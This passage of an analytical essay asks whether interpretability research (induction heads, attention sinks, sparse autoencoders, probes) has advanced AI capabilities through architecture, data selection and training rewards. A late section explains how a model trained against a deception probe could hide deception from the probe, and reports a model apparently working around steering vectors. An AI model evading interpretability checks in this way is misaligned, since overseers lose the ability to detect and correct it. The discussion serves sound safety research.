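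- **Induction head task.** A special marker appears somewhere in a string of random tokens and again at the end. The model has to give the token that followed the marker the first time.
- **Associative recall.** The model sees pairs of keys and values, then one of the keys again, and has to give its value. After "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the answer is 2.

Two-layer models got these scores:

| | Induction head task | Associative recall |
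|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D (existing state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces (existing state space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| Attention | 100% | 100% |
| H3 (new design) | 100% | 99.8% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the existing models lacked two abilities, which were remembering the token that follows a particular event and comparing tokens across the sequence. They designed the H3 layer to have both. It computes

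output = Q × diag(shift(K) × V)

where Q, K and V are three versions of the input, as in attention, and × multiplies matching entries. "Shift" and "diag" are two state space models. The first holds the last few tokens, and the second can hold information for the rest of the sequence. In the example above, the layer can find the value of "a" like this:

1. At "2", the shift model still holds the previous token, "a".
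2. Multiplying by V lets "2" through because it comes just after "a".
3. The diagonal model stores "2" while the other pairs go past.
4. At the final "a", multiplying by Q releases the stored "2".

The first step does the job of the previous token head in an induction circuit, and the last step does the matching. Fu and colleagues also describe H3 as loosely inspired by linear attention, an older approximation of attention that takes less compute, so the circuit was not the only source for the design.

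They then trained language models with about 125 million parameters on 50 billion tokens of web text. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 20 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
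| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

Without attention, H3 closed 3.0 of the 3.4 points between Gated State Spaces and the transformer, so the recall tasks had pointed to a real weakness. The hybrids at the bottom of the table did better than the transformer, but H3 improved the hybrid by only 0.2 points, since two ordinary attention layers can already do the recall. This is one comparison at one small size, but it suggests that most of the hybrid's advantage over the transformer was available without H3. A major developer later adopted this kind of hybrid design.

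### Hyena and Mamba

The team behind the next design, Hyena, included several of H3's designers. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) describes its test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". The team made the tasks harder, using longer sequences and larger vocabularies to find where a model breaks down, because a vocabulary of ten tokens shows only whether it can recall anything at all.

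A Hyena layer alternates between long convolutions, which are weighted sums over earlier tokens, and multiplication by versions of the input. The team used associative recall to compare ways of building the convolutions. On sequences of 131,000 tokens, Hyena recalled the right value 97.2% of the time, compared with 0.1% for Gated State Spaces. In language modelling, a Hyena model with 355 million parameters reached a perplexity of 9.2, against 9.1 for a transformer, using 18% less training compute.

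High scores on the synthetic task were a poor guide to recall in ordinary text. Hazy Research's *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* (2023), from a Stanford group that had worked on H3, describes training 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. It reports that gated convolutions, the family that includes Hyena, "struggle with recall on real language". The group had spent weeks revising its recall task. A circuit finding can suggest an ability to test, but researchers still have to work out which version of the test matters for language.

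Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, used the induction head task together with selective copying, in which a model must copy some tokens and ignore others scattered among them at random. Earlier state space models apply the same A and B to every token, so they cannot choose what to remember. Mamba calculates part of its update rule from the current token. In the simplest case, the update becomes

x_t = (1 − g_t) x_(t−1) + g_t u_t

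where g_t is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. When g_t is close to 0, the model ignores the token and keeps its memory. When it is close to 1, the model replaces its memory with the token.

Adding this selection mechanism to an older state space model raised its accuracy on selective copying from 18.3% to 97.0%, compared with 57.0% for H3. On the induction head task, Mamba was trained on sequences of 256 tokens and solved sequences of more than a million, while no other method worked beyond twice its training length.

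Mamba did well on language too. Mamba models with up to about 1.3 billion parameters matched transformers built with a strong recipe. A Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 63.3% on a set of common benchmarks, compared with 61.7% for Pythia-6.9B, a transformer more than twice its size trained on the same dataset.

The recall tasks clearly influenced Mamba, but selection also has an older source. Gu and Dao prove that the gates in classical recurrent networks are a special case of selection. They also say that earlier researchers had tried limited forms of it in state space models, but that the need for computational efficiency had kept the field to designs without it. Gu and Dao got around this with an algorithm that makes better use of the fast memory on a graphics chip, and that algorithm did not draw on interpretability research.

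### Whether the gains lasted

H3 worried some people in AI safety. The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presents it as a real example of a danger that had seemed mostly theoretical, though it says neither H3 nor Hyena is likely to shorten AI timelines much. In the comments, Chan says that concern about H3 was one reason for writing *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* with Hobbhahn.

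Chan thought H3 itself should not change anyone's mind much. Other researchers had credited interpretability with earlier advances, but Chan knew of none that had contributed to state-of-the-art models, "especially not any that have persisted with scaling". Chan was not entirely reassured, because a single lasting advance could have a very large effect.

Another commenter replied that interpretability had led to just as few lasting improvements in alignment. They thought that every paper using interpretability to advance capabilities relied on Anthropic's work on transformer circuits. Anthropic had set out to understand transformers in general, and that knowledge is useful to anyone who designs architectures. The commenter expected research aimed narrowly at models' values to advance capabilities less. If that is right, H3 is a better guide to exploratory work on circuits than to the rest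 of the field.

Chan's objection has since weakened. In September 2025, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-Next, a model whose weights anyone can download. According to Alibaba Cloud, it replaces standard attention with a combination of Gated DeltaNet and gated attention. Gated DeltaNet is a form of linear attention that, like Mamba, carries a fixed-size state. Its designers presented it as an improvement on Mamba-2, Mamba's successor. Gu and Dao call H3 the basis of the best-known state space architectures. So a large developer has released a model whose architecture descends in part from H3.

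Qwen3-Next is only one model, and it keeps some attention layers. It is good evidence that hybrids can be worth building, but not that they beat transformers at the largest scales. The companies with the strongest closed models do not publish their architectures, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models are hybrids.

It is also hard to say how much credit interpretability deserves. Alibaba Cloud says its new design improves in-context learning and computational efficiency. These benefits explain why the company wanted a hybrid, but not where its engineers got their ideas. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* quotes Hyena's designers as writing that their work "would not have been possible" without, among other things, research on the mechanisms of transformers. That sentence is not in the acknowledgements of an April 2023 draft of the Hyena paper, which thank colleagues for discussion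 and feedback and list funders. Even the stronger wording reveals little about what the designers would have done without the circuit work, because researchers tend to be generous when they thank people.

### Small tasks before large training runs

Some of the same researchers turned this way of working into a general procedure. In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) screen new designs on six small tasks, then fit scaling laws to the promising designs. Three of the tasks are versions of associative recall, including one with irrelevant tokens mixed in and one with keys and values that are several tokens long. The others are selective copying, memorising a fixed set of pairs, and compressing a whole sequence into a single token. The compression task came from an interpretability finding that early layers gather information from several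 tokens into one position.

The team tested 21 designs this way, using models with only two blocks of layers. Each run takes minutes. Based on the published settings, a typical recall run needs roughly 10^15 FLOPs, about 1/4,000 of the smallest compute budget in the scaling experiments. Screening one design takes a few hundred such runs, but by the same rough estimate, this still uses less compute than training one of the language models in those experiments.

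In the second stage, they trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, at eight compute budgets, and estimated the best loss each architecture could reach at each budget. Hybrids did best in both stages. On the small tasks, hybrids were 8.1% more accurate on average than designs with only one type of layer. In the language models, the best share of attention layers was 25%. The new designs had up to 20% lower perplexity than strong existing ones for the same compute.

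The procedure is only useful if the first stage predicts the second. Poli and colleagues report that higher scores on the tasks go with lower perplexity at every budget. They call the relationship linear but give no correlation coefficient in the text. The main chart in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* covers only five versions of Hyena, which the team had improved step by step using the tasks. The relationship was noisier across architecture families. The ranking also depended on the data. When the models read single bytes instead of word pieces, the transformer fell behind even designs with no attention.

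In a similar test, *Mechanistic Capability Probes as a Cheap Screen for Sequence-Mixer Architectures* (Ghods, Kalidoss and Hazan, 2026) measured how closely average scores on small tasks tracked training loss across four architectures at 150 million parameters. The correlation was −0.97 for the values and −0.80 for the rankings, negative because better scores go with lower loss. With only four architectures, these figures are weaker evidence than they sound. A rank correlation of −0.80 means that one pair of neighbours was in the wrong order, and a random ordering would do at least that well 4 times in 24. Only two of the architectures were also tested at a billion parameters, where they kept the same order.

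Even so, the procedure partly answers the argument that engineers cannot use circuit findings because those findings describe a finished model. Researchers can use the discovery of an induction head to choose an ability to test, small tasks to eliminate designs that lack it, and scaling laws to check whether the remaining designs are better at larger sizes. When interpretability and scaling laws are combined this way, better methods for either could make the other more useful for capabilities.

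However, this process does not require anyone to look inside a network. The tasks measure behaviour, and researchers could have chosen them without knowing about any circuit. Fu and colleagues credit associative recall to a 2016 paper by Ba and others on a different kind of memory, published six years before the induction-head paper. Olsson and colleagues added a reason to think that such a simple task mattered for language.

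### Attention sinks and gated attention

A second finding about the inside of transformers has affected how developers build and run them. Many attention heads give much of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Xiao and colleagues formally identified this "attention sink" in 2023. The usual explanation is that each head's attention weights have to add up to 1, so the attention must go somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first token is always available.

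Many attention heads depend on the first few tokens of a text. A model that reads an endless stream of text has to discard old tokens to save memory, and its predictions collapse once those first tokens are gone. Xiao and colleagues applied this finding directly in a method called StreamingLLM, which keeps the first few tokens along with the most recent ones and requires no further training of the model.

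Gated attention is a change to the architecture itself. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, most of them at Alibaba, compared more than 30 variants of attention. The best one multiplied the output of each head by a gate:

Y′ = Y × σ(XW)

where Y is the head's output, X is the layer's input at the current token, W is a set of learned weights, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the gate is close to 0, the head adds almost nothing, wherever its attention goes. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

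In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 and raised the MMLU score from 58.8% to 60.8%. The drop in perplexity is a reduction in loss of about 0.045, slightly more than the 0.03 that separates Gopher from Chinchilla on the corrected scaling law, though the two figures come from different text and are only roughly comparable. Using a similar number of extra parameters for more attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.95. The gate helped less in a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, where it reduced the loss by only about 0.008.

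The gate also made training more stable. At one high learning rate, the ordinary model failed to train, while the gated model did better than it had at the lower rate. When the team extended the context window to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a test of long-context ability, compared with 31.7 for the ordinary model. The gate slowed the model by less than 2%.

Alibaba used gated attention in Qwen3-Next. The paper on it won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2025. Alibaba Cloud quotes the selection committee as writing, "we expect this idea to be widely adopted".

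Knowledge of attention sinks probably had little to do with the main gain. Qiu and colleagues tested several gates that left much of the sink in place:

| Version of the 15-billion-parameter model | Attention on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| Separate gate for each head | 4.8% | 5.76 |
| One gate shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.80 |
| Gate applied before attention combines the tokens | 29.7% | 5.82 |
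| Gate that cannot go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.90 |

The last version barely reduces the sink but gives nearly half of the improvement. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gains partly to sparsity (the gate is often close to 0) and partly to the nonlinear step the gate adds between two linear ones, which lets the layer represent more complicated functions. They also suggest that sinks may not harm a model's long-context performance within the length it was trained on.

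The researchers say they first compared positions and types of gate, and then proposed that the best one would reduce attention sinks. Gates had been common in neural networks since the 1990s. In 2023, Bondarenko and colleagues had used one to reduce extreme concentrations of attention so that smaller transformers would be easier to compress. Research on sinks helped explain why the gate changes the model's behaviour, especially on long texts, but the gate came from older designs and a large set of training runs.

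Whether this work counts as mechanistic interpretability depends on how broadly the term is defined. The account of attention sinks explains a network's behaviour through its parts, which meets a broad definition, but finding it didn't require tracing a circuit or naming a feature. The purpose of the research matters more for judging capability spillover. Xiao and colleagues wanted models that could handle long streams of text, and Qiu and colleagues wanted better attention layers. Their results show that engineers benefit from looking inside networks, but they are weak evidence about how much research aimed at safety or understanding contributes to capabilities, because these engineers studied the networks' internals themselves.

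### The two paths step by step

The table applies the five steps from a finding to a better model to each path:

| Step | Recall tasks | Attention sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests a change | Partly. The tasks reveal a missing ability, and designers have to invent a way to supply it. | Directly in StreamingLLM, loosely in gated attention |
| Researchers can test it | Yes, in minutes on tiny models | Yes, though the gate took full training runs |
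| The gain survives at scale | For hybrids, in tests up to 7 billion parameters. Hyena still had trouble with recall in real text. | For the gate, up to 15 billion parameters, with gains that varied a lot |
| Developers adopt it | Qwen3-Next uses a related layer | Qwen3-Next uses the gate |
| Would not have happened otherwise | Doubtful for hybrids, more plausible for H3 | Unlikely for the gate, likely for StreamingLLM |

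Induction heads inspired the first path. The H3, Hyena and Mamba papers all cite them and test their models on related tasks. Potts therefore has good reason to connect the discovery to better state space models, and the claim that interpretability has had no impact on capabilities research no longer holds.

The case that these designs depended on the discovery is much weaker. Associative recall and gating were years old, and researchers had already combined state space layers with attention. But the recall task had been available since 2016, and H3 appeared in the same year as the induction-head paper. That timing suggests the paper helped researchers see what to fix. Without it, they would probably have noticed the recall problem somewhat later, since it showed up in the perplexity of every state space model they trained on text.

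StreamingLLM depended much more closely on a finding about the network's internals. An engineer who didn't know about attention sinks would have had little reason to keep the first few tokens of a text and discard thousands of later ones.

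## Can interpretability guide training directly?

Developers choose a model's training data and which behaviour to reward, as well as its architecture. Interpretability tools could inform the choice of data and rewards without changing the architecture, and several teams have now tried this. Their results test the structural view's claim that engineers can't use interpretability to improve capabilities.

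### Splitting a gradient update into features

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay by Thomas McGrath, presents the most ambitious version of the idea. Goodfire sells interpretability methods, so the essay is better evidence of what people hope for than of what works. McGrath argues that developers understand training only at the level of scaling curves. To learn how a model will behave, they have to train it, test it, change something and train again. With "intentional design", they would use interpretability tools to see what a model is about to learn from each example and choose which parts to keep.

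McGrath's illustration is a text in which the model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at maths, but also teaches it to talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, McGrath starts from the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each activation changed slightly. A sparse autoencoder supplies a list of features, each with its own direction. The score of feature i is

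a_i = average over t of f_i(t) × (d_i · g(t))

where t runs over the tokens, f_i(t) is how active the feature is at token t, d_i is the feature's direction, and g(t) is the gradient at that token. If a_i is negative, a stronger feature would lower the loss, so training on the text will tend to strengthen it. In the pirate example, the affected features include some that nobody meant to teach, such as encouraging language and phrases beginning with "So".

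This score, like the slope for an induction head's strength, describes a network with fixed weights. But on new data the score can be far from zero, and it gives a rough idea of what the model is about to learn. An engineer can use that to decide whether to leave an example out or change it.

According to McGrath, deleting the pirate directions from the gradient before each update doesn't stop the model from learning pirate speech along with the maths, because it learns the speech another way. Suppose that two directions, p and q, both make pirate words more likely, but q is only a tenth as effective. If p is deleted from the gradient, the model still mispredicts the pirate words, so the gradient keeps pushing it along q, and after enough steps it talks like a pirate anyway.

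McGrath says other algorithms avoid this problem by not working against what the model learns from the data. He also concedes that a developer could fix the pirate example more simply, by generating maths solutions in ordinary English. Intentional design would have the advantage of needing no extra data. McGrath hopes it will eventually let models learn from far fewer examples, with written feedback in place of a single score. That would be a major gain in capability, but so far it is only a prediction.

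### Steering a model while it trains

Preventative steering, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues developed in 2025 in work with Anthropic, is one method that doesn't work against the training data. It uses persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that represent character traits. To find the vector for sycophancy, for example, researchers average the model's activations over sycophantic answers and subtract the average over ordinary answers. They then add this vector to the activations while the model trains on flawed data, and stop adding it when training ends.

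Adding the unwanted trait during training can reduce how much of it the model learns, although this seems backwards. Suppose the model must shift its activations by T along the vector to fit the data. Without steering, it learns the whole shift. If the developer adds c, the model has to learn only T − c, and only that part remains when the steering stops. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that steering removes the model's need to shift in that direction. The loss can fall without the model learning the trait, so there is little pressure to learn it another way.

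In practice, preventative steering improves alignment only partly. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination (stating falsehoods as facts). Without steering, these traits rose from 4–34% to 89–100%. With the strongest steering, sycophancy ended at 28% in one model but 60% and 76% in the others, and hallucination was still at least 70% in all three. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points as the steering got stronger, so it had no clear effect on capability.

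The steering also changed how often models complied with harmful requests, which nobody had targeted. In the largest model, steering against hallucination cut the success rate of harmful requests from 91% to 6%, a much bigger change than in hallucination. Tang and colleagues think much of this drop may come from restoring refusals that training on the hallucination data had weakened. Steering against sycophancy made one model slightly more willing to comply with harmful requests. Each of these figures comes from a single run, but they suggest that the "hallucination" vector also affects behaviour other than hallucination.

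Inoculation prompting is a much simpler way to apply the same principle. The developer instructs the model to show the unwanted trait during training, then drops the instruction afterwards. Wichers and colleagues, in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), point out that this requires only a change of prompt. Tan and colleagues, in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found no significant difference in scores from ordinary fine-tuning on MMLU or on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

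*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared steering with prompting in nine experiments, each with one trait for the model to learn and another to avoid. On average, neither method was better than the other at both. But prompting works badly when the model can't or won't show the trait on request. Three further experiments tested this weakness, using a new cipher, hate speech and a model that hadn't learned to follow instructions. In these, prompting was among the worst methods, while steering succeeded in two of the three.

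That is an advantage for steering, but another method that doesn't use interpretability did at least as well. Riché and colleagues trained a small add-on to the network, called an adapter, to produce the unwanted trait. They attached it while the model learned its task and then removed it. They didn't need to find a direction in the activations or know what it represented. Versions of this method worked in all three of the difficult experiments and gave the best trade-offs overall, although the margins of error were wide.

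### Probes as rewards

Goodfire's best-documented attempt at intentional design concerns hallucinations. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, to correct its own false claims. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and checking facts with a stronger model and web search is expensive. They trained probes to do the scoring:

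1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, searched the web and labelled the claims in Gemma's long answers as supported or hallucinated. It also graded Gemma's attempts to fix the false ones.
2. From these labels, two probes learned to locate factual claims and estimate whether each one was false. Two more learned to grade retractions and corrections.
3. When a claim looked false, Gemma had to decide whether to keep, retract or correct it, and write a response.
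4. The reward was the relevant probe's score multiplied by ratings for legibility and staying on topic. The probe read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, whose weights never changed.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model when Gemma wrote 32 versions of each fix and kept the best. Prasad and colleagues break this down as follows:

| Source of the improvement | Reduction in hallucinations |
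|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10% |
| Fixes inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35% |
| The fixes themselves resolve false claims | 13% |

Only the first of these comes from the trained model alone. The others require the probes to keep running whenever someone uses the model. With the same monitoring and inserted fixes but no reinforcement learning, the original Gemma had a reduction of around 31%, so roughly half the benefit didn't depend on using the probes as rewards.

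When each method chose the best of 256 fixes, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those of a simple alternative, prompting Gemma to rate its own fixes from 1 to 10. Gemma's activations therefore contained information about the quality of a fix that its ratings didn't capture. An ordinary reward model trained on the same Gemini labels would be a closer comparison, because the information about what was true came partly from Gemini and the web. Gemini also graded the final results, although the team checked many of its grades by hand.

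General performance hardly changed. MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, GSM8K rose from 72.3% to 73.0%, and most other scores moved by less than half a point. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4, down from 63.6), so it hadn't just learned to say less. I would count this gain in reliability as capability spillover in a weak sense, because a model that invents fewer facts is more useful to customers, even though it can't solve harder problems.

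### Finding the data behind a behaviour

Developers can also use probes before training, to decide which examples to leave out. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri tried this in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), after noticing a fault in OLMo 2 7B, an open language model. The fault appeared during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the accepted answer in each pair over the rejected one. Before DPO, the model refused requests such as one to spread false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words. Afterwards, it often complied, but only when the request included a formatting instruction like the word limit.

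They traced the fault in three steps:

1. They took 150 requests that the model had refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. For each, they subtracted the average activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer. The mean of these differences gave one vector for the fault.
2. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted answer.
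3. They ranked the pairs by how closely the two vectors pointed in the same direction.

In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with an offensive request and the rejected answer refused. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating DPO cut the harmful behaviour by 63%, without lowering scores on tests of mathematics or instruction following. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels instead cut it by 78% but slightly lowered mathematics scores. The probe also identified which of the twenty language models that wrote the training answers were the worst sources. Removing the data from the worst four was the crudest filter, but it reduced the behaviour most, by 84%.

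Xiao and Aranguri also tried ranking the pairs with a language model as judge and with a gradient-based method. Both did better than the probe when only a few pairs were removed but worse when 30,000 were removed, and they cost at least ten times as much to run. So a simpler method exists, but it was less effective overall in this experiment.

That success may depend a lot on the behaviour they chose. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to remove seven behaviours from a later OLMo model, including the use of bold type, a liberal political lean and a habit of telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked 25,000 training documents with probes, other activation-based methods, gradients and a language-model judge, removed the top 10%, and trained again. For most behaviours, no method clearly beat removing documents at random. They could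 reliably filter out only refusal.

Their ranking methods did work when the cause was clear. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause broad misbehaviour in a model, with 6,000 harmless conversations, and had each method remove half of the total:

| How they chose what to remove | Misaligned answers after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 18.7% |
| At random | 13.9% |
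| Gradients | 12.2% |
| Activations | 6.1% |
| Probe | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 0.0% |

The judge, which only read the text, did better than every method that looked inside the model. Rosser and Lee suspect that the other behaviours were hard to filter out because the model had already learned them as part of a general assistant character, which almost any assistant data brings out. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the same behaviours. The experiments used a small sample of the data and a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute, so filtering might do better in a full training run. But if Rosser and Lee are right, even a perfect ranking of the documents wouldn't give developers much control over such traits.

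In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, also from Goodfire, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast what a model would learn before training it. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the accepted and rejected answers in Dolci, a widely used preference dataset. They predicted that groups of features that were more active in the accepted answers would become more active in the model's own answers after DPO. The forecasts accounted for about 90% of the variation in the measured changes, but 58% for behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt, such as flattering people who propose speculative physics.

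This partly fills the gap between describing a trained network and predicting the effect of a design choice. But the forecasts only cover which behaviours the data will strengthen, not whether the model will become better at anything.

To act on the forecasts, Bhalla and colleagues changed the reward. In theory, the best result of this kind of training is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

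where r is the answer's reward and β limits how far the model can move from where it started. Suppose that two answers are equally likely and equally good, but one flatters the user and its reward is higher by β. Training will make the flattering answer e times, or about 2.7 times, as likely as the other. Subtracting λs from the reward, where s is a probe's score for flattery and λ sets the strength, can cancel the difference.

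In four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, this restored or strengthened refusals of harmful requests while keeping much of the accuracy that DPO had added. Inoculation prompting, a simpler method, gave no consistent improvement here, so the interpretability method had a clear advantage. More specific behaviours were harder to change. Bhalla and colleagues targeted four, including flattery about physics, but got a statistically reliable reduction in only one, the invention of links to sensitive resources. When they pushed harder against sycophancy in general, accuracy fell but sycophancy stayed near its level before DPO.

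### Choosing data for better performance

So far the gains have been in alignment and reliability. Other teams have tried to use the same tools to make models perform better or learn from less data, with mixed results.

Yang, Nie and colleagues at Meta (2025), in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, chose small sets of instructions that activated as many different features as possible. A Llama model trained on 1,000 examples chosen this way from the Alpaca dataset followed 26.8% of test prompts exactly, compared with 18.3% when trained on the 1,000 longest instructions. With 3,000 examples, choosing by length did slightly better, at 30.3% to 29.8%. Training on all 52,000 examples gave 36.2%. Longer texts activate more features (the correlation is 0.92), which helps explain why length is a strong baseline.

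*Follow the Features* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) selected only 100 training examples and got results competitive with, but not consistently better than, two existing selection methods. In one test, training on the selected examples beat training on the full dataset on a combined measure but scored lower on a standard set of benchmarks.

Selection seems to work better when the aim is to fill a known gap. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) looked for safety-related features that existing training data never activated, and generated examples to activate them. Training on 4,000 real and 4,000 generated examples gave safety results close to those from 120,000 ordinary ones. *Concept Influence* (2026) used a single vector to pick the safest 5% of a dataset. According to a summary of the paper, the resulting model was as capable as one trained on the full dataset, with much less harmful behaviour. In both cases,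 developers get safer models from less data, which saves effort but doesn't raise performance.

The clearest capability gain comes from Tsinghua University. Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Teach the Way It Thinks*, used sparse autoencoders to organise 103,000 mathematics problems for reinforcement learning. Their method, SAERL, works like this:

1. A small model attempts each problem, and the researchers calculate how training on its attempts would affect each feature.
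2. They keep problems with strong effects, drop those that would repeat the effects of others, and add problems that the small model always fails. About 43% of the dataset remains.
3. They sort the problems into ten groups with similar features, and order each group from easy to hard using a difficulty score predicted mainly from the features.
4. Each training batch comes mostly from one group, with a few problems exchanged between groups.

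The table compares SAERL with ordinary reinforcement learning and two other ways of ordering the problems. Accuracy is the average over six mathematics benchmarks, and "steps" is the average number of training steps needed to reach an accuracy that every method eventually achieved.

| Method | Accuracy, 1.5 billion parameters | Steps | Accuracy, 7 billion parameters | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
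| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 49.5% | 537 | 60.0% | 313 |
| Easy to hard, using existing difficulty labels | 50.6% | 463 | 60.7% | 430 |
| Ordered by the geometry of ordinary activations | 49.5% | 640 | 61.4% | 250 |
| SAERL | 52.6% | 310 | 61.9% | 223 |

In the smaller model, SAERL raised accuracy by 3.1 points and needed 42% fewer steps. About a third of the accuracy gain came from solving two more problems on AIME24, a 30-problem competition. Ordering by difficulty alone achieved about a third of the total gain. In the larger model, SAERL beat the method based on ordinary activations by only half a point, so most of the benefit there didn't require a sparse autoencoder.

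Even so, an interpretability tool has improved capability through something engineers control, so the general claim that interpretability gives them nothing to adjust is wrong. The saving in the smaller model is close to the factor of two that developers gained by correcting Kaplan and colleagues' advice on allocation. But that correction applied to an entire, very expensive training run, whereas SAERL speeds up one later stage, in one subject, and the saving shrank to 29% in the larger model.

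SAERL also works without anyone knowing what any feature means. Jing and colleagues used the sparse autoencoder to measure which problems were alike and what a model would learn from them, and used statistics for the rest. A defender of the structural view could reply that this shows a measuring tool is useful but is little evidence that understanding mechanisms is. That distinction matters little for predicting spillover, because researchers who publish better sparse autoencoders supply the tool either way.

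### Training on the signals used for checking

Using interpretability tools in training may make them less reliable for checking finished models. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a probe detects deception. The model can avoid the penalty by being honest, or by representing deception in a form the probe can't read. Both lower the penalty equally, so the training signal doesn't favour honesty.

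Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the model. The model in training can affect the copy's activations only through the text it writes, so it can't evade the probes just by hiding the evidence inside its own network. It could still learn to write falsehoods that the frozen copy represents as true. After training, the reward probes were about as good at picking successful fixes as before, whether they read the frozen copy or the trained model. Prasad and colleagues conclude that in this case the model found it easier to learn the behaviour than to evade the probe, but accept that more training might change that.

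Other signals have held up less well. When Bhalla and colleagues used a refusal vector to steer a model during training, the vector had less influence afterwards. Recomputing it from the trained model only partly solved the problem. They suggest the model had an incentive to work around the steering. Filtering data should be safer in this respect, because training never rewards the model for evading the probe used to select its examples.

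Critics of intentional design make the broader objection that researchers can't yet identify everything that goes on in a network, so when they block what they can see, training may push the unwanted behaviour into the parts they can't. McGrath agrees that this tension is real. He suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing, much as researchers keep test questions out of the training data. The training tools would have to need little compute because they run constantly, while the testing tools could be slow and thorough because a developer needs them only before release.

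The protection this gives depends on whether the two sets of tools fail in different ways. Suppose each tool misses 10% of harmful behaviours, and training removes everything the first tool detects. The second will still catch 90% of what is left if the tools' failures are unrelated, but none of it if both miss the same behaviours. McGrath acknowledges that the most successful tools share an assumption about how networks represent information, which limits how different they can be. He expects more from AI agents that investigate a model at length, but calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them in a frontier training run.

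## Are the differences in measurement and cost shrinking?

To find out how much an interpretability tool misses, researchers need to measure how good an explanation is. They have borrowed the loss, the measure used for scaling laws.

### Scoring explanations by loss

A common score called "loss recovered" combines three losses. M is the model's normal loss. Z is its loss after researchers disable the part they want to explain, for example by setting its activations to zero. R is its loss when they put their explanation in place of that part. Then

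loss recovered = (Z − R)/(Z − M)

The score is 100% if the model predicts as well with the explanation as it did originally, and 0% if the explanation is no better than disabling the part.

Causal scrubbing extends this idea to circuits. Any explanation of a circuit implies that some information doesn't affect the result. Researchers replace the activations carrying that information with activations from an unrelated text. If the explanation is right, the loss should hardly change.

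In an early test, researchers applied causal scrubbing to induction heads in a small model with two attention layers. On tokens where copying from earlier text is especially helpful, the model's loss was 0.160. The loss rose to 0.213 when they gave the induction heads an unrelated text to work from. The standard two-head account, which they tested first, recovered only 35% of this 0.053 difference.

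The weakest part was the claim about what the head looks for, which recovered 51% on its own. The real heads also used information from other first-layer heads and considered the last three tokens instead of just one. An account with these additions recovered 89% according to the researchers' summary, or 86% according to their detailed results. Some researchers who worked on the induction-head paper guessed the scores roughly right, so the gaps in the standard account probably didn't surprise them.

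Even a perfect explanation would not improve the model, because it would only reproduce the model's existing loss. Raising the explanation's score from 35% to 89% taught the researchers a good deal about induction heads, but the model's loss stayed at 0.160.

Loss recovered can also make an explanation look much better than it is. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions, they recovered 98.2% of the loss. But the resulting loss was what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

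Both figures can be right because setting the activations to zero raises the loss a lot, while the last small reductions in loss take a great deal of compute. By Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, a model trained with a tenth of Chinchilla's compute would have a loss only about 0.08 higher than Chinchilla's. If setting the activations to zero raised the loss by 4.4, for example, the missing 1.8% of that increase would also be about 0.08.

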